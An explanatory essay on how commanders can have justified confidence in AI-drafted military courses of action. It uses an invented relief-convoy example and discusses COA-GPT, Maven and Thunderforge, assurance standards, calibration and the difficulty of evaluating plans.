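# Justified Confidence in AI-Generated Military Courses of Action

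## Courses of action and the AI tools that draft them

In military planning, a course of action is one of several alternative ways to accomplish a mission, described in enough detail for a commander to compare it with the others and choose. Staff officers have long written these alternatives by hand, which can take hours or days. Armed forces now use AI tools for parts of the work. Many of the newer tools use a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Such a tool is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who makes the decision. Here that person is the commander, who is responsible for the result no matter who or what wrote the draft.

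### The planning sequence

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, and decision. The US Army's Military Decision-Making Process has the same core steps but has separate steps for comparing courses of action and writing orders.

The staff begins with mission analysis, working out what its superiors want, which forces and how much time it has, what limits it must respect, and what the enemy will probably do. It then develops courses of action, usually two or three that differ in some real way. It tests each one by wargaming, in which officers play the plan through move by move, with someone acting for the enemy, and look for where it fails. The staff then compares the surviving options against criteria such as speed or risk. The commander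 approves one, changes it, or sends the staff back to work, and the staff turns the approved version into orders. When time is short, several of these steps run at once.

An error in one step of this chain carries into the steps that follow. Park and colleagues point out that a maneuver plan based on a wrong estimate of the enemy may fail, however carefully the staff drew it up. A plan based on a wrong estimate of a road may fail too.

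A finished course of action sets out which units do what, where, when and for what purpose, and normally includes a map sketch. Army doctrine also lists tests that a valid one must pass, which are relevant to grading plans.

### A convoy and three routes

We use one invented example throughout. A staff must move a relief convoy of twenty trucks, carrying water and medical supplies, from a depot to a town. The trucks leave at noon and must arrive by 18:00. Floods have damaged the bridge on the main road. According to an engineer's report that is now three days old, the bridge can carry one loaded truck at a time. The staff gives all this information to an AI tool, which returns three routes and recommends the first because it is the quickest.

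| Route | Distance | Time | Fuel for the trucks | Escort vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main road, over the damaged bridge | 60 km | 3 hours | 600 litres | 2 |
| B: northern detour, over an intact bridge | 150 km | 5 hours | 1,500 litres | 4 |
| C: southern track, through a ford | 90 km | 4.5 hours | 1,200 litres | 3 |

All three meet the deadline on paper. The table looks equally tidy whether the figures in it are good or bad.

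### How a language model drafts the options

The best-documented example is an Army research system, which *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes in enough detail to follow from input to output. The system used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which later models have long since surpassed, but its procedure is still a fair guide to how such tools work.

The designers put everything the model needed into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it writes, rather than retraining the model. A fixed part of the prompt states that the model is assisting a military commander, gives short excerpts of doctrine (forms of maneuver such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks) and lists the commands the model may give to units. The user then adds the mission. In the test case, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the hostile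 forces and seize an objective on the far side. The user also supplied the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every known friendly and hostile unit.

From this the model writes several courses of action within seconds. Each has a name, a brief description of the strategy and a command for every friendly unit, and the software draws the plan on a map. The user picks one and types comments, and the model revises the plan accordingly. In the experiment, one comment was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Goecks and Waytowich worded two comments in advance and used them for every plan. This makes the comparison between plans fairer, but gives little evidence of how well the model would handle a real commander's half-formed objections.

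After approval, the program runs the plan many times in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and counts points and losses. This test is a small benchmark, a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Goecks and Waytowich report that their system drafted sound plans faster than a human expert and earlier AI methods.

For the convoy, the prompt would include the depot, the town, the deadline, the engineer's report, the condition of the trucks and perhaps a few pages of doctrine on convoys. If the commander then wrote "keep off the ford, it rained last night", the model would write a new draft without Route C. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to write a formula to account for the rain.

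When a language model works alone, it produces a travel time such as "4.5 hours" by predicting text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the figure equals distance divided by speed. Designers can connect the model to a route calculator or a simulator and have it copy the figures from there, and many current tools work this way. A commander cannot tell from the finished table whether the model predicted a figure or copied it.

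### Two older kinds of planner

An optimiser does a narrower job, solving a problem that someone has already written as a quantity to minimise and a set of conditions to meet. Let *T(r)* be the travel time of route *r* in hours, *L(r)* the lowest load limit of any bridge on it, and *w* the weight of a loaded truck. The convoy problem might then be to minimise *T(r)*, subject to *L(r)* ≥ *w* and *T(r)* ≤ 6. With the figures above, the program returns Route A. If an engineer lowers the bridge's limit below *w*, Route A is ruled out and the program returns Route C, which is half an hour quicker than Route B. On a problem of this size, the program can also prove that no permitted route is faster than the one it returns. But it doesn't account for rain on the ford unless somebody has written in a condition about it.

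A reinforcement-learning planner has no such formula for the plan. It plays a simulated mission many times, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually shifts towards the choices that earned more. The scoring in the StarCraft scenario illustrates such a reward. It gives ten points for each unit that advances over a bridge and ten for each enemy unit destroyed, and deducts ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge already crossed. Whoever sets these numbers makes a military judgement, in this case that getting one unit across a bridge is worth as much as destroying one enemy unit. A planner that learns from them will apply that judgement even in situations where no officer would agree with it. The planner also usually needs retraining when the mission changes, whereas a language model needs only a new prompt.

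Park and colleagues distinguish systems that follow written rules, which are easy to inspect, from systems that learn to go straight from raw data to an output, which are hard to explain. This difference matters to anyone who has to defend a decision afterwards. Language models complicate it a little because they will produce an explanation for anything on request, but that explanation may not describe how the plan came about.

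### What is in use

Park and colleagues also observe that most technical details and test results for military planning systems are secret. The evidence below is therefore incomplete and varies considerably in quality.

The most widely used system is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to have software pick out objects in surveillance footage. It now combines satellite images, radar, ship trackers and other feeds on one map. By March 2026, all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, were using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

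In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with an established place in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Feinberg as writing that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Test and evaluation means systematically collecting and interpreting evidence about whether a system does what its users need. Feinberg was promising such evidence, so his memo should not be treated as evidence that Maven meets those needs.

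The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, used the term "course of action" when he demonstrated Maven in public that month. As DefenseScoop describes the demonstration, a user marks an object on the map as a target, and the system then proposes ways to strike it and helps find the best asset for the job. Stanley called the result a course of action, but it is much smaller than the plan that the staff process above produces. An official statement that Maven generates courses of action is therefore true in Stanley's sense, but it doesn't establish whether Maven can draft a full plan.

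NATO has its own version. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June and that the alliance's security board had cleared it for classified networks. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from the end of November, reports only an initial operating capability and says that everyone in Allied Command Operations can use the system. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Colonel Arnel David, the director of NATO's Maven task force, says it has more than 10,000 users. NATO has used the system in exercises to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses. None of this shows whether the system produces sound plans. Security accreditation concerns whether it can be trusted with secrets, and a secure system can still produce a bad plan, such as one that routes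 a convoy over a bridge too weak to carry it.

Thunderforge comes closer to the staff process. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced the project with the company Scale AI in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it was meant to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of it in a tabletop exercise that June, when the project was still at an early, experimental stage, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Scale AI has since advertised an e-book under the title *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but in the advertisement it doesn't explain what it timed or what it compared the result with. Even if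 the 36% figure is right, it doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, in which AI agents under human supervision are meant to support operational planning among other tasks, MeriTalk reports. COA-GPT is still a research testbed, which the Army took to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Its researchers can now swap one AI component for another without rebuilding the system, so a test result applies only to the particular combination of components tested.

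### The Iran campaign

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports the firmest statement about the use of AI in combat operations there, from a video by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command. Cooper did not name any system, but he said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

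Officials have been more specific about logistics, which is closer to the convoy. Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, described the command's use of Maven to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Technical staff sat beside the operators and built about 33 small applications in the first two weeks. One found diplomatic cables relevant to bases and overflight rights. Another summarised the past day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Samuelson said this used to take four or five people hours. These tools report what has happened, and staff still decide what to do next.

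The evidence beyond this is weaker. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported from unnamed sources that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes Claude's role, arguing that it is an interface to Maven's other components and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, goes furthest and says that Maven generated courses of action for strike units in the campaign, but his source is Stanley's talk, which DefenseScoop presents as a product demonstration. It seems safest to treat AI-drafted courses of action in the Iran war as reported but unconfirmed.

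One event from the first day is still relevant to the convoy. A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and preliminary findings indicate that US intelligence records were never updated to show the change. Klare notes that it remains unclear whether AI played any part, and that officials thought human error was the more likely cause. Either way, a tool that used those records would have repeated the mistake, and its speed would have left people less time to find it.

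Most of the public claims are about speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and that these systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. A convoy commander faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The tool produced the three routes in seconds and put Route A at the top, but the engineer's report is three days old, the origin of the travel times is unknown, and the tool might put the northern detour first if asked again. With noon approaching, what would the commander need to know before sending twenty trucks down one of these roads?

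## What justified confidence means

The commander needs good reasons to believe a fairly specific claim, such as that all twenty trucks will reach the town by 18:00 if they take Route A. Confidence in a stated claim about a system is justified when it is no stronger than the evidence for that claim supports. Much of what people call trust in a tool does not meet this standard.

### From a software standard to the Pentagon

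The term "justified confidence" comes from software engineering. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2019) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. According to the standard, people generally need such grounds before they depend on a system, especially a complex or new one. The more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds should be.

ISO replaced that edition in December 2025. The new edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), keeps the definition and adds a note that assurance is always about a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, the uncertainty, the duration and the conditions. "The tool is good" is too vague to be a claim, but "Twenty loaded trucks leaving at noon today will reach the town by Route A before 18:00, with a probability of at least 95%,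 if the river rises no further" is specific enough. Neither edition explains how to measure any particular property, so an organisation can use the vocabulary correctly without having measured anything.

The term entered US defence policy in 2021 through *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The commission took the term from the ISO standard. It found that the testing methods for older systems were not good enough for AI, and that agencies therefore "lack common metrics" for judging whether AI systems will perform as intended. Individual agencies could still have had plenty of metrics of their own. The finding is also five years old, so it doesn't show how good the metrics are now.

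The commissioners also asked how much confidence in the machine is enough, which is the question a commander actually faces. They left the answer to the people using AI, but it depends on how the harm of failure compares with the benefit of success. Suppose Route B is safe, arriving two hours sooner by Route A has value *S*, losing trucks at the bridge would do harm *F*, and the bridge holds with probability *p*. Route A is the better choice only if *pS* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*). So *p* must exceed 0.95 if the loss would be 19 times as bad as the early arrival is good, but only two-thirds if it would be twice as bad. The formula gives the threshold, but the commander still needs evidence about what *p* is.

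*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a slide presentation from August 2022, summarizes the idea as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence." Elliott (2022) wrote it on behalf of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, where Elliott was head of testing. Elliott acknowledged that testers can cover only a fraction of the situations an AI system will meet and that success is hard to define, and finished by asking the audience what metrics to use.

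A month later the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop for the Army. According to the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that no standard method existed for assessing trustworthiness across AI products. She pointed out that radar has eighty years of small changes, tests and operator experience behind it, while AI has very little. Another participant, Marvin Langston, said that AI was not yet capable of presenting courses of action in the unpredictable conditions of military command. His remark was soon out of date, since COA-GPT was drafting courses of action for a simulated battle by 2024. Frase's point has held up better, because a testing history takes time to build and each new version of a model makes part of it less relevant.

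The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) then recommended that the Air Force formally adopt the concept. The report describes confidence as something users build over time from direct evidence, whereas older discussions treated trust as a yes-or-no matter. Unfortunately, it also describes justified confidence in terms of how well a system can justify its own decisions. This confuses the system's justifications with the commander's grounds for believing the claim, which are what count. The confusion is dangerous with language models because they can justify any course of action on request.

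### Tate's definitions

The committee took its other key definitions from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. A system is trustworthy, in Tate's sense, to the extent that it meets three criteria:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
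2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

The third is the easiest to forget. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its bored driver to take over suddenly after hours of nothing happening. Such a car isn't trustworthy, however good its software, because people are bad at taking over like that. In a real case, software for reading medical scans helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection rates.

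A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on who the authority is and what could go wrong. A trustworthy system is not assured if nobody has tested it, and an untrustworthy one can be assured if the tests missed its fault.

Tate compares AI with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. The convoy's commander has difficulty knowing both how much weight the bridge will bear and how far to rely on the tool that recommends driving over it.

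### Trust, accuracy and feeling sure

JFAC, the Pentagon's Joint Federated Assurance Center, defines trust as a belief about what another party will do, and trustworthiness as the degree to which that party deserves trust. People can trust a bad tool or distrust a good one, and experimenters can measure which they do. A tool's trustworthiness does not depend on whether anybody knows about it, but a person's justified confidence in the tool depends on the evidence that person has. Two commanders using identical software can therefore have different levels of justified confidence if only one of them has read the test results.

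Official sources use "assurance" inconsistently. ISO uses it for the grounds of confidence, while JFAC uses it for the confidence itself. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses it for whatever makes "a compelling case" that a system is trustworthy. An official who calls a tool "assured" could have any of these meanings in mind.

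Accuracy is the share of right answers on some set of cases. It is evidence, and often the best available, but its strength depends on which cases were used and how many. Nineteen right out of twenty and 1,900 right out of 2,000 are both 95%, but the second supports much firmer confidence. ISO makes the related point that reducing uncertainty can be worth the effort even if the estimate doesn't change. If an engineer reinspects the bridge this morning and finds the same load limit as three days ago, no figure in the plan changes, but the commander's confidence in the plan is much better founded.

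*The Ethics of Belief*, a Victorian essay by the philosopher W. K. Clifford, is the classic treatment of feeling certain. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them by recalling how often it has come home safely, and sends it to sea with a clear conscience. It sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of the deaths, and would have been just as guilty, though "not found out", had the ship arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him.

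### Confidence in the tool and in this recommendation

Whoever approved the tool had to decide whether it is good enough for convoy planning in general, while the commander has to decide about Route A today. Evidence about the tool's general performance helps with the commander's decision, but it can also mislead badly.

Conformal prediction attaches a set of possible answers to a model's output, built so that the set contains the true answer in, say, 95% of cases. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained at the National Academies workshop that this figure is an average. For a group that makes up less than 5% of the cases, the set could miss the true answer every time and the guarantee would still hold.

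An overall success rate can mislead a commander about a particular convoy. Suppose a planning tool has recommended a usable route for 950 of 1,000 past convoys. In 40 of the 1,000, the quickest road crossed a damaged bridge, and the tool got all 40 wrong. It made only ten mistakes in the other 960, a success rate of about 99%. A commander whose quickest road crosses a damaged bridge would be badly misinformed if told that the tool is 95% reliable. For other convoys, that figure is slightly too low.

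Roth also presented newer methods that maintain the 95% rate within each of many overlapping groups, provided that someone specifies the groups beforehand. This is progress, but someone still has to think to include damaged bridges as one of those groups.

A commander can also have justified confidence in a recommendation without having it in the tool that produced it. If an untested tool recommends Route B and an officer drove that route this morning in a loaded truck, the commander can be fairly confident in the recommendation because of the officer's drive.

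### Five conditions

Neither ISO nor Tate sets out what a commander needs as a list of conditions. The following argument is a reconstruction from their definitions. A commander has justified confidence in a recommendation when:

1. there is a stated claim;
2. the commander has evidence that bears on that claim;
3. the present situation lies within the conditions that the evidence covers;
4. someone has checked the known reasons for doubt;
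5. the commander's confidence is no stronger than the evidence supports.

The first condition is already a problem in the convoy example. The tool recommends Route A because it is the quickest, at three hours. But the bridge can carry only one loaded truck at a time. If each crossing takes five minutes, the last truck waits 95 minutes for the other nineteen and arrives after about 4 hours and 35 minutes. That still meets the deadline but is slightly slower than Route C, unless the ford also causes a queue. So Route A may meet the deadline without being the quickest, and the commander can't tell from the recommendation alone which of those two claims to rely on.

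Evidence has to be relevant to the claim that matters. Comparing the tool's past travel-time estimates with the times real convoys took would provide evidence about the deadline, and the engineer's report provides evidence about the bridge. A figure for how much faster staffs plan with the tool does not help assess either.

Confidence also depends on how closely the test conditions match the current ones. If the past convoys all drove on dry roads in summer, their travel times are little help in predicting travel on a road after a flood. The engineer's report covers the bridge as it was three days ago, and the river may have risen since.

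The age of that report is also the most obvious known reason for doubt, and a radio call to the engineer might resolve it. The fourth condition requires checking only known doubts, since nobody can check unknown ones, and it doesn't require that the check remove the doubt. If the engineer doesn't answer, the doubt remains, and the commander should be less confident in Route A.

The fifth condition makes the middle three more or less logically redundant, because evidence from the wrong circumstances supports very little confidence anyway. Listing them separately is still useful because it helps a staff know what to check.

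### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge, the staff weighs the trucks, and the commander is 95% confident that the crossing will go well. If the bridge then collapses under the third truck because of a crack that no inspection could have found, the commander's confidence was still justified. At 95%, about one such claim in twenty will turn out false, so a single failure doesn't show that the figure was too high. A long run of failures would show that, and this is the idea behind calibration as a statistic.

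Suppose that nobody checks anything and all twenty trucks get across. Clifford's verdict on the shipowner applies here, but the problem is practical as well as moral. The staff records the trip as a success for the tool. After a few more trips like it, the records look like evidence that the tool judges bridges well, when they mostly reflect a strong bridge. To avoid this, someone would have to write down at the time what the staff knew and what it checked.

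The third case is a tool that has been right on fifty routine supply runs and is now being used for the flood. The National Academies committee expected that continued good performance on low-risk tasks would make users more confident about high-risk ones. This is a very plausible prediction about users, but their added confidence is justified only to the extent that the easy and hard tasks share whatever makes failure likely. Fifty runs on intact roads are decent evidence that the tool can read an order, add up fuel and estimate driving times, but no evidence about how it handles damaged bridges. The commander may stay confident in those basic skills but should not extend that confidence to the bridges, much as the shipowner should have asked what the earlier voyages showed about the state of the hull.

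### Staff officers don't come with statistics

A commander doesn't ask for an operations officer's failure rate before asking for a plan, so it may seem unfair to demand a failure rate from software.

Sometimes, however, headquarters do check predictions against outcomes. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, General Eisenhower depended on forecasts from his chief meteorologist, James Stagg. The National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* describes how Eisenhower's chief of staff had Stagg prepare a forecast each Monday, treating Thursday as the day of the invasion, and then compared it with the actual weather. The test was small but well designed, with a stated claim and conditions close to those of the real decision. Eisenhower also often stopped by Stagg's office to ask about the day's weather, and according to Smithsonian magazine's *One Weather Forecast Changed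 the Course of WWII*, he came to trust Stagg through these conversations.

Credentials and self-assurance would have been worse guides. Stagg was a geophysicist with little forecasting experience. Irving Krick, whose American team advised Stagg, had the backing of the head of the US Army Air Forces and claimed accuracy up to five days ahead. On 1 June the Americans concluded that the invasion could go ahead on the 5th. Stagg sided with the British forecasters, who correctly expected storms, and Eisenhower postponed the invasion.

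The forecasters knew less than the success of the landings on 6 June suggests. The break in the weather arrived as they had predicted, but a modern meteorologist quoted by Smithsonian magazine says they were wrong about its causes. If they had missed it, the next possible date would have been 19 June, when a severe storm struck. Nobody could have foreseen the storm two weeks earlier, and Eisenhower afterwards thanked "the gods of war".

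Most staff officers never have their predictions checked every week, as Stagg's weather forecasts were before D-Day. Their commanders rely on other evidence: shared training, months of working together, and the answers an officer gives under questioning. An officer who knows nothing about fords will often say so or at least hesitate, but a language model can produce an equally tidy table whether or not it has reliable information about them. An officer's habits also change slowly, whereas a supplier can replace the model overnight without any visible change on the screen. And if every headquarters uses the same model, its blind spots affect all of them at once.

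The commander has less informal evidence about the tool than about the officer, and so needs more formal evidence. This is easier to get for the tool, because a staff can run it on a thousand old problems in an afternoon, far more than an officer would agree to work through. The objection is right that confidence in human planners is often less justified than commanders suppose, but that seems to be a reason to test human planners more.

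### Every battle is new

If no two operations are alike, the evidence never fully covers the present situation, and the third condition can't be met. Advocates of the concept concede much of this. The National Academies committee said that AI models in the field are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues for evidence from tests across varied conditions before anyone calls an AI system ready, but accepts that complete confidence is impossible because there will always be unknown unknowns.

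The new situation has to match the old ones only in the features that affect whether the claim is true. Every day's weather is new, for example, but Stagg's practice forecasts were still informative. The relevant features differ from one part of a plan to another. Driving times and fuel use depend on load, gradient and road surface, which recur in convoy after convoy. An engineer can inspect a bridge to assess its strength. But an enemy who might ambush the northern detour may change its behaviour in response to the plan.

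This reply works well for a relief convoy but less well for an opposed river crossing, where most of what matters depends on the enemy. For such plans the objection largely stands, and justified confidence will usually be low. A commander who must choose by noon can still reasonably pick a plan with a 60% chance of success if the others are worse. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that chance as 90% and therefore send no scout vehicle ahead and keep no trucks in reserve.

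### Plans that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect advanced AI to produce strategies that are better than human ones but that commanders can't understand. They compare this to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which General Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines to attack the city from the rear. General Sherman, an excellent soldier, thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. They also cite a move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved decisive.

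Hill and Blair argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. They also argue that asking the AI for its reasons won't help much, because a commander under time pressure will struggle to tell a real explanation from an invented one. If justified confidence required understanding a plan, commanders would have to reject the best ones.

Justified confidence doesn't require understanding the system, at least on the five conditions above. An explanation is one possible source of evidence. Tate similarly holds that explanations are useful when they improve people's reliance on a system or support a claim about it. Some explanations also require no insight into the machine's reasoning. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) presents a design for the Brazilian armed forces that includes a tool to recommend transport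 and resupply routes. The tool would list the risks of each route and give a justification traceable to the data it consulted. A commander who can see that the recommendation of Route A rests on a three-day-old report has learned something important about it, even without knowing how the tool ranked the routes.

Hill and Blair propose cross-checking, in which several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data before they shoot. A plan the systems agreed on would go to the commander, and a human would step in when they disagreed. The value of their agreement depends on how independent the systems really are. If three systems each go wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a thousand cases. If all three rely on the same outdated report on the bridge, they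 may well be wrong together whenever the report is. The method also has a particular problem with brilliant plans, because a plan that only one system is able to find will show up as a disagreement.

The Vicksburg example is also weaker than it looks. Sherman understood Grant's plan but disagreed with it, and he had served under Grant long enough to have other reasons for following it. People also remember the baffling plans that worked, so a fair test would need to count the ones that failed too.

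A commander can check much of a plan even when the AI hasn't explained it. If the AI proposes an odd route for a convoy, the staff can find out whether the bridges will hold, whether there is enough fuel and whether the trucks can arrive by 18:00, all without knowing why the AI prefers that route. These checks could justify confidence that the plan is viable. Confidence that it is better than the other routes needs further evidence, such as a record of earlier plans that looked equally odd and turned out better than their alternatives. AlphaGo could build such a record because every game of Go ends with a winner. A convoy takes only one of its possible routes, so the staff can't observe how the others would have gone.

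## Grading a plan that has no single correct answer

Researchers usually score an AI system by comparing its answers with the correct ones. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays can get a point for each one it finds, because doctors have already established which patients had fractures. There is no answer key for the three convoy routes, since the staff sees the result of only the route the convoy takes.

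More records would not fully solve this problem. A headquarters that ran hundreds of similar convoys and chose each route by lot could compare the average results, but commanders choose routes deliberately. If they use the bridge when the river is low and take the detour when it is high, the records will make the bridge look safer than it is, because they include no crossings at high water.

Even the outcome that the staff sees depends partly on luck. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of success and another has 70%. A success is only about 1.3 times as likely under the better plan (0.9 / 0.7), so a single success is weak evidence that the staff had the better plan. A failure is more informative because it is three times as likely under the worse plan (0.3 / 0.1), but the better plan still fails one time in ten. An ambush on the northern detour also depends on what the enemy knows and decides,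 so the detour has no fixed chance of success that a staff could estimate from past trips.

There may also be several good plans. One sensible officer might prefer the detour because its bridge is intact, while another might prefer the ford because it saves half an hour. A scorer with a single reference answer would mark one of them wrong. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts military planning with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems where each solution has a monetary value in saved labour. A military option has to balance risk to the force, risk to the mission and how well its tasks serve the objective, which can't be measured in a common unit.

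### Valid, good and successful plans

US joint doctrine sets five tests that a course of action must pass before it is worth comparing with others. The Army's version uses "suitable" where joint doctrine uses "adequate".

| Test | What it asks | In the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would the plan accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | The supplies must reach the town by 18:00 |
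| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | The bridge must hold a loaded truck, and the fuel must last |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and risk? | Arriving sooner must justify the chance of losing trucks |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Route A with a 12:30 start would not count as a fourth option |
| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when, where, how and why? | Somebody must know what to do if a truck breaks down on the bridge |

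A plan that passes all five tests is valid. Software can check some things, such as whether 1,500 litres of fuel are available, but acceptability is a judgement about how much risk a town's water supply is worth. The convoy tool's three-line table would fail the completeness test because it gives only a route, a time, a fuel figure and a number of escorts.

A good plan compares well with the alternatives, given what the staff could have known when it chose, while a successful plan is one that worked. Route B may be valid and still a poor choice if the bridge is sound and the town is nearly out of water. A good plan can fail, as it did when the bridge had an undetectable crack, and a staff that checks nothing can succeed with an invalid plan. The US Air Force's comparison of AI and human planners scored viability, which is a matter of validity, so it did not measure how good the plans were.

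Goecks and Waytowich put most of the doctrinal tests into COA-GPT's instructions, which required the model to explain in its overview of each plan why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. This probably helps the model write better drafts, but it doesn't help a grader, since the model can write the same explanation for a bad plan. The instruction that every friendly unit must receive a command was more useful to a grader, since a program can count the commands.

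### Running the plan in a simulator

Without an answer key, researchers have relied on simulators, human experts and, more recently, other language models. In a simulator they can run every option, including those the commander rejects, which they can't do in the real world.

COA-GPT's 2024 test shows the method at an early stage. The scenario, Operation TigerClaw, gave the friendly side 16 units, mostly armour, against 17 enemy units defending the far bank of a river. The built-in AI of the game StarCraft II controlled the enemy. Enemy ground units went to fixed positions at three crossings and fired on whatever came within range, while the one enemy aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT gave each friendly unit a single order at the start, which the unit followed until the battle ended.

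Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT's results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, and with those of earlier reinforcement-learning planners. The best of those planners had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT, working from text alone and without human comments, beat all of the earlier planners on average score. A version that also received a picture of the battlefield did about as well as those planners. Scores rose after human comments, and the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert's mean.

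That was an impressive result for a model that could not change its orders once the shooting started, but by then a person had supplied some of the tactics. The second of the two prepared comments was an instruction to send only the scout to one bridge and divide most of the remaining force into two groups, one for each of the enemy's artillery units. An improvement after such a comment shows that the model can follow good advice, which is useful but different from planning well alone.

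For judging how well the model plans, the experiment's fifty results for each version of the system are also little better than five. They came from five plans, each run ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich point out, so repeated runs of the same plan come out much alike.

COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other planners', and the human expert lost the fewest. The overall score partly hides this, because a unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost still adds ten points. *WARBENCH* (2026), another military benchmark, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the errors of attrition warfare. Goecks and Waytowich suggest a less worrying explanation for the losses: a single opening order leaves no room to react. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment can't separate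 their effects.

The game showed that the model's orders were executable and that its plans usually worked against this particular enemy. Because that enemy did not move, the game could not test how the plans would fare against one that did. Goecks and Waytowich listed a more realistic opponent as future work.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, give some idea of how much the opponent matters. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, has 50 invented scenarios, from air defence to humanitarian evacuation. In the main comparison, they kept the friendly plan fixed and varied how hard the enemy searched for a reply. The friendly side won 46 of the 50 simulated fights when the enemy used a single randomly drawn plan, but 41 when the enemy drew eight plans and used the best. A win rate is therefore of rather little use without a description of the enemy.

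The drop matters more than the absolute numbers, because a simple attrition formula decides the fights, no military expert reviewed the scores, and the tested planners were random samplers, not language models. The formula also scores each side's plan separately, so an enemy that searches harder finds a stronger plan of its own but does not look for the weak point in the friendly one. A real opponent might well do more damage.

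Vidra and colleagues also found a mistake in their own test of sensitivity to framing. A setting that should have changed how each scenario was framed only stored a label, so the test showed a change of exactly zero, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a steady planner. They fixed the mistake and reported it. A secret evaluation could contain the same kind of mistake without outsiders ever finding out.

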